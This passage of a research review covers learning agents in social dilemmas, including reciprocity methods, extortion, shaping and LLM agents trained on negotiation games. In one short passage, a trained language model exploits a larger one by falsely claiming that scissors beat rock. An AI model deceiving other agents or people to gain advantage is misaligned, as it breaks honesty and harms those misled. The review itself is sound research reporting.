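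2. If they differ, the agent simulates many copies of the game. Half start with the actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on.
3. The difference between the co-player's average rewards in the two halves is its gain, which the agent adds to a running debit.
4. Once the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps, then clears the debit and cooperates again. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the co-player more than α times the debit, where α is greater than 1.

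In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs, a co-player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperator. During the punishment it gets −2 per round instead of −1, so it loses 1 per round. At γ = 0.96 a single round of punishment doesn't quite outweigh the gain, but two rounds do.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the co-player does best to cooperate whenever the agent does, provided that in every state

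V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect) > d/γ

where V₂ is the co-player's expected return and d is the most it can gain from a single deviation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this becomes 1/(1 − γ) > 1/γ, or γ > 1/2, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. The proof also assumes that the selfish policy is the co-player's best reply while the punishment lasts.

In Coins, two amTFT agents earned 63 each, close to the 68 that two unconditional cooperators each earned. Against a selfish policy, amTFT lost 14, while an unconditional cooperator lost 56. A co-player facing amTFT earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. A permanent defector can still exploit amTFT each time amTFT returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α with every punishment to limit this.

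They also tested a stricter agent, which defects forever once its co-player does anything its own cooperative policy would not have done. Two of these agents earned only 2 each, no better than two selfish ones. Cooperative policies can differ in harmless ways, such as the route to a coin, and any such difference makes the strict agent defect. In amTFT's simulations, a harmless difference produces no gain on average, so it adds nothing to the debit.

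None of this involves a co-player that learns, so Lerer and Peysakhovich fixed one player's policy in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner came to cooperate with amTFT, but it learned to take coins of both colours when its partner always cooperated or always defected. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* describes a similar experiment with a tit-for-tat teacher and a Q-learning student in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A fixed policy can therefore teach cooperation if it reciprocates. The frozen DUOS policy, which failed to teach cooperation, mostly defected.

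amTFT's main cost is information. The agent needs the co-player's rewards and a simulator of the game, which it has to run during play. Learned Q-values can replace the simulations, but small errors add up in the debit. Accurate values are also hard to learn, because cooperative policies never take the other player's coins and so provide no data on what happens when someone does. Lerer and Peysakhovich needed a second round of training, with selfish and random play mixed in, before the learned values were good enough.

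Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, removed the advance training. Their agents learn during play what a player earns when everyone cooperates (V_c), what it can get by defecting (V_d), and how low the others can push it (V_r). The number of punishing games that suffices is then

K = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, this gives (0 + 1)/(−1 + 2) = 1. Jacq and colleagues use average reward without discounting between games, so one punishment exactly cancels one defection. Their agents must see each other's actions and rewards and agree on when to explore, since exploration would otherwise look like defection.

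### Matching how helpful the co-player is

Switching between two policies gives an agent only two levels of cooperation. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) instead put reciprocity into the reward, so that an agent could also match levels in between. The reciprocating agents were called imitators, and the selfish learners alongside them were called innovators.

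An imitator learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own expected return. It adds these effects up, giving older ones less weight, to get a score for the innovator's "niceness". (A Reciprocator's influence balance is a running record of the same general kind.) It then applies the same estimates to its own actions to score itself, and trains on the game's reward plus a term proportional to

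−(own niceness − innovator's niceness)²

The penalty works in both directions, so an imitator also loses reward by being much nicer than the innovator.

In Coins, pairs of an imitator and an innovator left more of each other's coins alone than selfish pairs did, but they did not reach the near-perfect cooperation that amTFT achieves. Eccles and colleagues attribute the gap to how easily a learner can recognize the response to its behavior. An amTFT agent switches abruptly between two very different policies, so a learner can easily connect its own defection with the response, whereas an imitator's response is graded and harder to notice.

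The graded approach did work in larger games. In Cleanup, where someone has to leave the apples to clean the river, one innovator and four imitators collected far more apples than a group of selfish learners. The innovator periodically set off to clean, and several imitators joined it. Eccles and colleagues then filled the game with copies of an innovator that had learned to clean, and let them keep learning without imitators. Contributions soon fell, so the innovator's cooperation depended on partners that kept reciprocating.

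### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) returned to switching with a method, RQA, that does not need the co-player's rewards. RQA uses the agent's own Q-values in place of the co-player's.

The agent first learns a model of its co-player. A network with memory summarises the co-player's recent behaviour, and the model uses this summary to predict a reply to each action the agent might take. (In a matrix game both players move at once, so the model can only learn which moves tend to go together.) Write Q(s, a, b) for the agent's Q-value in state s when it plays a and the co-player plays b, and b̂ for the predicted reply to a. The agent trains its two policies on

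Q_C = Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂, a)

Q_D = Q(s, a, b) − α′ · Q(s, b̂, a)

The second term is the return the agent would expect in the co-player's position, playing b̂ against someone who plays a. Under the cooperative policy the agent tries to raise this return, and under the defecting policy it tries to lower it. RQA therefore punishes by trying to harm the co-player, whereas amTFT punishes by acting selfishly.

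In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. If we ignore later rounds, an agent that predicts its co-player will cooperate values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 4, so it cooperates if α is above 1/3. If it predicts defection, the values are 4α and 1 + α, and the threshold is again 1/3. With α above 1/3, the cooperative policy therefore cooperates even with a co-player it expects to defect.

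To protect itself, the agent keeps a running sum of shortfalls:

G ← max(0, G + shortfall)

The shortfall is the value the agent would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, minus the value after the co-player's actual move. Morri and colleagues define it with Q_C, but the swapped term doesn't depend on the actual move, so it cancels, leaving the loss to the agent's own expected return. When G passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for K steps, resets G to zero and goes back to cooperating. Because G never drops below zero, a co-player can't use earlier generosity to offset later defection.

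An amTFT agent thus bases punishment on its co-player's gains, whereas an RQA agent bases it on its own losses. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both punish the same move. In other games, a co-player can cause a loss by playing badly, without gaining anything, and an RQA agent punishes that too.

### What switching achieved against a selfish learner

Morri and colleagues first paired a selfish PPO learner with a version of their agent that always uses the cooperative policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent earned 0.7 and the learner earned 3.7, close to the 0 and 4 they would earn under complete exploitation.

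In the Traveler's Dilemma, the scores were 4.9 and 8.5. Each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. If one player names 10 and the other names 9, the player who named 9 receives 11, which is 1 more than for matching, and the co-player receives 7, which is 3 less. The only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

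They then added switching in two forms. One used policies they had trained in self-play and then frozen, while the other learned both policies during play with the PPO learner. The table shows social welfare at the end of training.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Switching, frozen policies | Switching, learned online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
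| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 ± 4 | 19.3 ± 1.7 | 16.8 ± 2.9 |

A total reward of 5.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that the players almost never exploited each other, because a round with a lone defector gives them only 4 in total. Both must have received about 3. The PPO learner therefore got less than the 3.7 it received with an unconditional cooperator, but three times what it received with another PPO learner. The RQA agent's own reward rose from 0.7 to about 3, so a designer who cared only about that reward would also have wanted the switch.

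The online result is the more impressive of the two because neither player began with a cooperative policy. It is less convincing in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the error ranges for 14 and 16.8 overlap.

RQA's results in self-play are less informative about reciprocity. Two copies of the cooperative version reached the best joint outcome in all three games, while QMIX, a method that trains agents on their combined reward, did not. But each copy was maximising an approximation of that combined reward, which largely removes the reason to defect. Morri and colleagues also tuned the methods in each game for the highest cumulative reward, so they apparently used the co-player's rewards to choose RQA's settings, even though an RQA agent never sees those rewards.

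### Where coordination is the difficulty

CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4×5 grid, in which either player can zap the other out of action for five steps. Morri and colleagues again paired RQA with a PPO learner, with five runs for each version. The apple and dirt figures in the table are for the PPO learner.

| | Two PPO learners | PPO with steady cooperator | PPO with switching agent |
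|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 |
| Apples collected | 40 ± 40 | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 |
| Dirt cleaned | 160 ± 40 | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 |
| Successful zaps by RQA (thousands) | – | 6 ± 5 | 12 ± 5 |

On average, switching did worse than steady cooperation. The ranges are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance, but switching clearly did not produce anything close to its gains in the matrix games.

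The learner cleaned somewhat more with the switching agent, so punishment may have pushed it in the intended direction. But punishment in this game also reduces the labour available for cooperation, because a player who is out of action cannot clean or pick apples, and the agent spends time zapping that it could have spent working.

Punishment also gives a learner little guidance in CleanUp-Lite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner punished for defecting has only one other action to try, but in CleanUp-Lite it could move out of range, zap back or clean, and cleaning brings no reward until apples grow. The best arrangement may be for one player to clean while the other picks apples, in which case punishing whoever doesn't clean is a mistake.

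Players can disagree about what counts as cooperation. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied a game where two players get nothing unless they choose the same one of two options. One option pays the first player 4 and the second player 1, which gives the higher total. The other pays each player 2, which is fairer. The researchers trained some amTFT agents to maximise the total and others to value equality as well. Pairs with different aims did much worse than pairs with the same aim. In a version of Coins with a similar conflict, amTFT agents counted some of each other's well-meant actions as defection and punished them.

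The proposed remedy is an agent that accepts several definitions of cooperation. Before punishing a co-player, the agent checks whether the co-player is cooperating under a different definition, and if so, it picks again from its own list. With this change, agents in the two-option game failed to coordinate only when their lists had no definition in common. The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up accepting the terms of a co-player that will consider only one definition.

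Jacq and colleagues also propose taking turns in symmetric games. They prove that rotating players through the roles of the arrangement with the highest total reward gives the worst-off player as much as possible. In CleanUp-Lite, the players would swap cleaning and picking from one game to the next. But they have to agree on the rotation first, and they can't work out whose turn it is from punishment alone.

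Punishment can still solve some coordination problems. Switching between the two policies brought Stag Hunt almost to its maximum. Tang and colleagues, who give agents a separate channel for fines, got four agents to hunt stags together by fining those that hunted hares. The group's reward fell from about 19 to almost zero when an untrained network decided which actions to fine. In both games, one outcome is best for everyone and the action to discourage is easy to identify, but neither is true of CleanUp-Lite.

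### What the agent must see and assume

An RQA agent sees the full state of the game and every move its co-player makes. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) tested an agent that lacks this information and watches only its own total reward. It cooperates while that total stays above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn with a defector. This worked in a fishing game where the players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other's catch.

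Luck can mislead an agent that judges its co-player only by the rewards it receives itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested such an agent in a version of the video game Pong in which scoring a point earns 1 and costs the other player 2. A co-player earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting against the reward-based agent, and 2.6 more against amTFT. They then replaced the loss of 2 with a one-in-ten chance of losing 20, which leaves the average loss unchanged. Cooperating was still better by 2.5 against amTFT, but defecting was now better by 5.7 against the reward-based agent, because in games of 1,000 steps that agent often detected the defection too late.

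RQA avoids that problem by using the expected value of each move, but its Q-values take both players' actions as inputs, so it cannot train without observing those actions. The policy update given in the paper also averages over the co-player's true action probabilities, although Morri and colleagues say that RQA needs no access to the co-player's policy. The agent's own predictions could replace those probabilities, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

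The swapped Q-value assumes that the co-player wants roughly what the agent would want in its position. Morri and colleagues require only that both players have the same actions and the same order of preferences, and they tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs. One player's cooperation was worth 11 to the other, but the first player would estimate 3 from its own payoffs. The agents still cooperated, since an estimate with the right sign is enough if α is large. But this test used two cooperative agents in self-play, so it doesn't show that switching works with a selfish co-player whose payoffs differ. The assumption would fail completely for a buyer and a seller, because the buyer's Q-values contain no information about what the seller wants. Eccles and colleagues' imitators have the same limitation, and in Coins the researchers had to swap the colours that the innovator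 saw.

Morri and colleagues restrict RQA to two players because, with only two, it is clear who caused a loss and whom to punish. Eccles and colleagues got reciprocity to work with five players, but only one was a selfish learner, and the other four were imitators built to match it. With several selfish learners, an imitator that stops cleaning the river to punish one of them also takes apples away from all the others.

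## How attempts to exploit can end in cooperation

The agents in the previous section reciprocate because their designers built reciprocity in. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, describe a route to cooperation that starts with agents trying to exploit each other. It has three steps:

1. An agent that can steer a naive learner learns to extort it.
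2. When two such agents train against each other, each one's attempt at extortion pushes the other towards cooperation.
3. A population that mixes naive learners with agents that can steer them supplies both pressures at once.

### Why two extortioners start to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues first studied this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients. Their payoffs are each 2 higher than those in the first section: 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. They trained a shaper to maximise its return over a naive learner's whole learning run. The shaper learned to extort the learner, even when the shaper began by always defecting.

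An extortioner holds its co-player's gain over mutual defection to a fraction s of its own. If two extortioners with fixed policies meet and their gains are x₁ and x₂, then x₂ = s·x₁ and x₁ = s·x₂. Both equations hold only if both gains are zero, so the extortioners do no better than two defectors.

But neither agent is giving its best reply. An agent that faces an extortioner gets s times whatever the extortioner gains, so it does better by cooperating more and letting the extortioner gain something. If both agents keep learning, both move toward cooperation. In the experiments, shapers that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other. Meulemans and colleagues think this is why M-FOS agents learned to cooperate when they switched from training against naive learners to training against each other.

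A group of only shapers could not escape mutual defection. A shaper keeps the same policy through a long series of episodes and updates its parameters only afterward, so the agents in such a group never see one another learn and have no evidence that answering defection with defection would increase their reward. Adding naive learners makes extortion more rewarding than plain defection, and the other shapers then make cooperation more rewarding than extortion. In the mixed group, mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, and even agents that started as unconditional defectors learned to cooperate.

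The same reasoning explains when LOLA succeeds. A LOLA agent predicts the learning steps of an imaginary naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. If it predicts only a few steps, the imaginary learner stays close to the real co-player, which is itself trying to extort, so both incentives are present. Over many steps, the imaginary learner drifts away from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The agents that looked many steps ahead had learned to extort, not simply to defect. When Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 steps of lookahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner.

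### Learning to shape from sampled play

Exact gradients are available only in very small games. For larger ones, Meulemans and colleagues derived COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). It learns from sampled play and does not require second derivatives, the co-player's policy, or the co-player's learning rule.

The difficulty it addresses is that a naive learner usually updates on a batch of games. If the learner plays 16 games in parallel, one action by the shaper has only a small effect on the learner's next update, about a sixteenth of the total. But the updated policy then affects all 16 games. With B parallel games, COALA-PG credits an action in game b with

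(1/B) · (reward in the rest of this episode of game b) + (1/B) · (reward in all later episodes of all B games)

and sums the resulting gradients over the games. An algorithm that looked only at game b would, with 16 games, give the later effects about a sixteenth of their proper weight relative to immediate reward. The shaper would then tend to take the immediate gain from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues find that the M-FOS update also gives too much weight to the current episode.

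In the tests, the COALA-PG agent used a recurrent network whose memory spans the whole series of episodes. Against a naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it kept the learner cooperating early in the series and exploited it towards the end. An agent with the same network but the M-FOS update defected from the beginning and earned less.

In a group of COALA-PG agents and naive learners, the COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners, although they weren't told which kind of co-player they faced. Without naive learners in the group, they failed to cooperate. With the M-FOS update, even the mixed group ended up defecting.

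The method also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup, where Morri and colleagues' switching agents had achieved little. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents playing with each other earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents using the other methods did. When its partner was a naive learner, the COALA-PG agent left it most of the cleaning. The naive learner still earned more than it did with the other shapers, because less zapping and a cleaner river led to more apples. These naive learners had a head start because they would have learned too slowly from scratch.

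### What the replication reproduced

Lee and colleagues tested their reconstruction of COALA-PG and confirmed the exploitation but not the cooperation. In the experiment with naive learners alone, it scored 1.376 and 1.401, above the 0.40 needed to pass. In the mixed group it failed, scoring 0.035 when it needed 0.5. A further attempt with the original number of optimisation steps also failed.

The reconstruction may differ from the original in a way that matters only in mixed groups. Still, no other team has yet reproduced the main result of the COALA-PG paper, which is that cooperation emerges from sampled play in a mixed population.

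Other results from the replication do support the second step. M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners earned about 1 per round, the payoff for mutual defection, when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. M-FOS agents that then trained against each other earned 2.988 out of a possible 3.

Exploiters need further training before they cooperate with one another. The tournament included four methods trained only against naive learners: M-FOS, its variant M-FOS-H, SHAPER and COALA-PG. They earned between 1.04 and 1.42 per round against one another, which means they mostly defected.

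COALA-PG came last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against the tournament's naive learner, it earned 2.02 to the learner's 1.93, so it had almost no advantage. The naive learner followed exact gradients and played longer matches than the learners COALA-PG had trained with, and COALA-PG's skill at extortion apparently did not carry over to it.

### One agent that adapts quickly and learns slowly

COALA-PG needs two kinds of agent, one that updates often and one that updates rarely. Weis and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Meulemans's, found that a single agent can fill both roles. A network that reads the whole history of a game can adjust to its co-player during the game without changing its parameters. This in-context learning lets the agent adapt quickly within each game, while ordinary training changes its parameters slowly between games.

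Weis and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five cooperation probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents saw only the moves and rewards, so they had to infer which kind of co-player they faced.

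The researchers trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or predictive policy improvement (PPI). In PPI, a network learns to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions with the best simulated returns. Across 10 runs, agents trained with both methods converged to cooperation.

The agents defected without the fixed strategies. They also defected when the fixed strategies stayed but each agent knew from the start whom it was facing, so variety alone is not enough. Variety helps because agents must infer what their co-player is like and adapt to it, and a learning co-player can influence how they adapt. An agent that already knows it faces another learner can simply defect.

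The test without fixed strategies is less conclusive for PPI because the researchers also changed its initial training data. PPI normally starts from 200,000 games between random strategies, but in this test it started from random moves. A2C had no such initial training and gave the same result.

Weis and colleagues then tested the steps one at a time, using PPI:

- **Adapting.** An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to recognise a strategy during the game and settle on the best reply to it.
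- **Extorting.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, taking the larger share of the reward. It earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from full mutual cooperation.
- **Cooperating.** They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Within each game, the pressure from one made the other more cooperative, and training then reinforced the change.

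Partway through the full experiment, agents again opened games by trying to extort the other learner, and cooperation rose as each game went on. They mostly defected against opponents they recognised as playing a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

A2C extortioners, which earned about 1.25 per round against the frozen agent, also moved towards cooperation when they trained against each other, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that these pairs no longer met any fixed strategies, so nothing required them to keep adapting to their co-player. If they stopped adapting, their co-player would no longer gain by cooperating.

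### Training language models on social dilemmas

Unlike these small networks, language models have absorbed human norms and often cooperate before any training on the game. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own rewards in three games, and all the models ended up playing greedily.

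One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves renamed A and B, so that the models would not simply recall it. In another, called Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without sending messages. Each knew how much the other valued each item.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds communication. In each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. The players exchange messages, then each requests a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Players average 50 each if all the coins go to whoever values them more, but only 27.5 if both always ask for everything and get five coins each. Models trained for their own reward told the truth about their hands and then asked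 for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then added Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent help a co-player when things have gone well for the agent and harm the co-player when they have not. The agent played against its current self about half the time and against stored earlier versions the rest of the time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with eight runs per game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models cooperated with copies of themselves and with an unconditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's reward first. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and the defectors were trained on their own rewards.

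| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Defector, defector | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, its copy | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |

The trained models lost little to defectors and earned well above the defection payoff with copies of themselves. With cooperators, they took more than half of the gains, but this is partly due to failed runs. Two of the eight runs in each of these games ended in greedy play. If the models from those two runs treated cooperators as the defectors in the table do, then in the other six runs of Trust-and-Split, the model and the cooperator each averaged about 43. In Split No-Comm, the same calculation gives about 131 for the trained model and 114 for the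 cooperator, so some exploitation remains.

Playing against their earlier versions was not enough to make the agents cooperate, since every run became greedy when the Advantage Alignment term was switched off. In contrast, the agents of Weis and colleagues learned to cooperate from varied co-players alone. An agent's earlier versions are probably much less varied than random strategies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a pool of random strategies would lead language models to cooperate.

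The method needs the co-player's rewards only during training. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed output.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained specifically to profit from a fixed opponent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, after about 50 training steps of Trust-and-Split. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. GPT-5 nano accepted similar claims in a single run. Against the fixed Advantage Alignment models, however, the same kind of learner ended up cooperating, because that earned it the most.

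Weis and colleagues ran a similar test, training an agent against a frozen one, but got the opposite outcome. Their frozen agent had learned to find the best reply to whatever it faced, so a co-player could extort it by making unequal cooperation its best reply. The Advantage Alignment models had instead learned to play so that a co-player gained nothing from being greedy.

### Language models that cooperate without adapting

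Weis and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and are trained on very varied data. The mechanism requires a model to adapt its play to its co-players out of self-interest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial models do this: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B.

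Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p. Suppose five players each contribute 20, an equal share of the target. The sixth keeps 20 for certain if it does the same, or keeps 40 with probability 1 − p if it contributes nothing. Contributing nothing therefore leaves it with more units on average when p is below 1/2, and fewer when p is above 1/2.

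When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, which could only cost them money. Some models changed their contributions when told that only their own payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 then contributed 0.3 units at zero risk, but still contributed 19.8 at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. When asked which choice paid more at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly, but they contributed nearly the same amount whatever the risk.

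Huynh and colleagues also had each model play with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the pool cannot reach its target, and if they always contribute 4, it reaches the target without the model's help. The best reply in both cases is to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently. The models played the best reply in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best reply was to contribute an equal share.

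Some early contributions could be reasonable, since the models didn't know that their partners followed scripts, but this doesn't justify contributing after the outcome was settled. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen3-235B contributed another 12.1 units and Grok 4.20 another 11.1 after the target was out of reach, while the other three models almost completely stopped contributing.

The models did respond to their partners in simpler ways. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when it played with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributes far more than its share. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained most of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk explained very little.

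Two such models may look as cooperative as two of Weis and colleagues' agents, but they cooperate out of habit rather than because of mutual pressure. A model that contributes out of habit gives a co-player little reason to cooperate in return. These were mostly smaller models meant for use at scale, and players in this game can't punish one player without hurting the rest. Stronger models, or the same ones in a two-player game, might adapt more.

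### When one side is much stronger

The process reaches the second step only if both agents can put pressure on each other. COALA-PG agents, for example, cooperated with each other but extorted the naive learners in the same group.

Garcia Segura and colleagues found the same imbalance between two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. One copy, the shaper, updated less often than the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its co-player earned 0.10, less than the 1 it would have received by always defecting. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the co-player continued to cooperate, and finally reduced it to almost nothing.

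This worked whether the co-player initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not have the same effect, so the shaper's advantage came from learning over a longer period, not just from having more information. The co-player probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped trying defection and so rarely saw what defecting would earn.

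The Qwen model's success against GPT-OSS-120B also fits this pattern. GPT-OSS-120B was about 17 times larger, but its parameters were fixed while the Qwen model trained against it. In both experiments, the side that could adapt to the other's behaviour for longer had the advantage.

A shaper can still benefit a weaker partner when their interests are close, because helping raises its own payoff. In Stag Hunt, two naive language models averaged 1.30 each, because 90% of runs settled on the worse equilibrium. When a shaper played a naive model, both earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the Prisoner's Dilemma so that the shaper's highest payoff came from mutual cooperation, without changing the co-player's payoffs. All runs then reached mutual cooperation, and the co-player earned 2.86 instead of the 1 it got with another naive learner.

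A weaker agent whose interests conflict with its partner's can protect itself by reciprocating under a fixed rule. A tit-for-tat player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can suffer at most one more one-sided defection than it inflicts, so its total reward never falls behind its co-player's by more than the gap from one such round, which is 3 with the original payoffs. The frozen Advantage Alignment models offered a similar defence in games with richer choices.

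But the learner that failed to exploit those models was no larger than they were, and the models were no longer learning. A more capable co-player might find forms of exploitation that the models don't recognise as defection, just as GPT-OSS-120B didn't recognise the false claim about scissors as defection. If the weaker side keeps learning, a shaper can also try to change the rule that protects it.

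## Whether cooperation survives competition between learning rules and larger groups

A designer who chooses learning rules by what they earn will drop a reciprocating rule if another earns more. Evolutionary game theory usually models this kind of competition with the replicator equation, in which a rule's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. Suppose some learners use rule F and the rest use rule S, and let a(F, S) be what an F learner earns on average against an S learner. A rare F learner meets almost only S learners, so F spreads if a(F, S) > a(S, S). Once F is common, S cannot spread again if a(F, F) > a(S, F).

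The published scores give a rough idea of whether Reciprocators would spread in a mixed population. In the original Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, a Reciprocator earned far more against a naive learner than a second naive learner did, so Reciprocators would spread among naive learners. Once they were common, though, a naive learner would earn as much against them as another Reciprocator would. Selection would then stop favouring Reciprocators, and M-FOS, which earned slightly more, could start to spread. In the 2026 tournament, the pattern is nearly reversed. A rare Reciprocator would do no better than the naive learners around it, but once Reciprocators were common, each would earn about 2.2 per round, compared with 1.93 for a naive learner. Neither team let the rules compete in a population, but other researchers have done so with simpler learners.

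### A rule that values fairness displaces selfish learning

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares selfish learning with a rule called fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). As in the experiments with LOLA, each player has five cooperation probabilities. Each player occasionally considers a small random change to its probabilities. A selfish learner adopts the change if it would raise its own payoff. An FMTL learner picks at random between two tests, adopting the change either if it would raise the players' total payoff or if it would narrow the gap between their payoffs. It mostly uses the first test when the two players earn about the same, and uses the second more often as the gap widens.

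Their main game has the same costs and benefits as the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. From 100,000 random starting points, about 6% of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others in mutual defection. When one player used FMTL, most pairs ended up cooperating. This worked even when both players began by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never left.

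At mutual defection the payoffs are equal and low, so the FMTL learner accepts changes that raise the total, which means cooperating occasionally. If the selfish learner takes advantage, their payoffs become unequal, and the FMTL learner applies the fairness test, which leads it to cooperate only when its partner does. Eventually it reaches a strategy to which cooperation is the best reply, and the selfish learner cooperates out of self-interest. Both tests are necessary, since learners that valued only the total cooperated unconditionally and lost out to selfish partners, while those that valued only fairness got equal but low payoffs. Learners that combined fairness with selfishness did about as well as purely selfish ones.

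McAvoy and colleagues then let the two rules compete under the replicator equation. The result depended on how many learning steps a pair took before selection compared their earnings:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning won, because FMTL learners pay for early cooperation before their partners have learned to return it.
- With somewhat more, whichever rule was already common enough kept its place.
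- From about 60 steps, FMTL won from any starting share. In simulations run until learning had settled, it took over from one learner in a thousand.

FMTL also displaced selfish learning in Stag Hunt and, given enough steps, in most of the other games. The exceptions were games where two selfish learners already reach the highest possible total payoff but divide it unequally. Selection acts on average payoffs, so it gives no advantage to a rule that only makes the division fairer.

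The result is encouraging for reciprocating learners, since FMTL also responds to gains and losses in kind. But an FMTL learner has to know both players' payoffs and how well a changed strategy would do against the co-player's current one. The evolutionary contest also included only two learning rules, neither of which tries to steer the other's learning, so it doesn't show how FMTL would do against a shaper like M-FOS.

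McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on extortion in which volunteers played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing that their co-player was a program with a fixed strategy. Cooperating in every round earned a volunteer the most whether the program was generous or extortionate. Volunteers initially cooperated in about 31% of rounds. By the end, they cooperated in 85% with the strongly generous program but in only 33% with the strongly extortionate one. The difference disappeared when volunteers knew that they were playing a computer. A co-player that refuses unequal deals leaves an extortioner little to gain, but it also gives up some of its own reward.

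### When selection favours noisy learning

All the agents in that contest judged payoffs exactly. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied how exactly a learner should follow its payoffs in the first place. Their players choose between cooperating and defecting, and now and then one of them compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ it would get from the other action. It switches with probability

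1 / (1 + e^(−β(π′ − π)))

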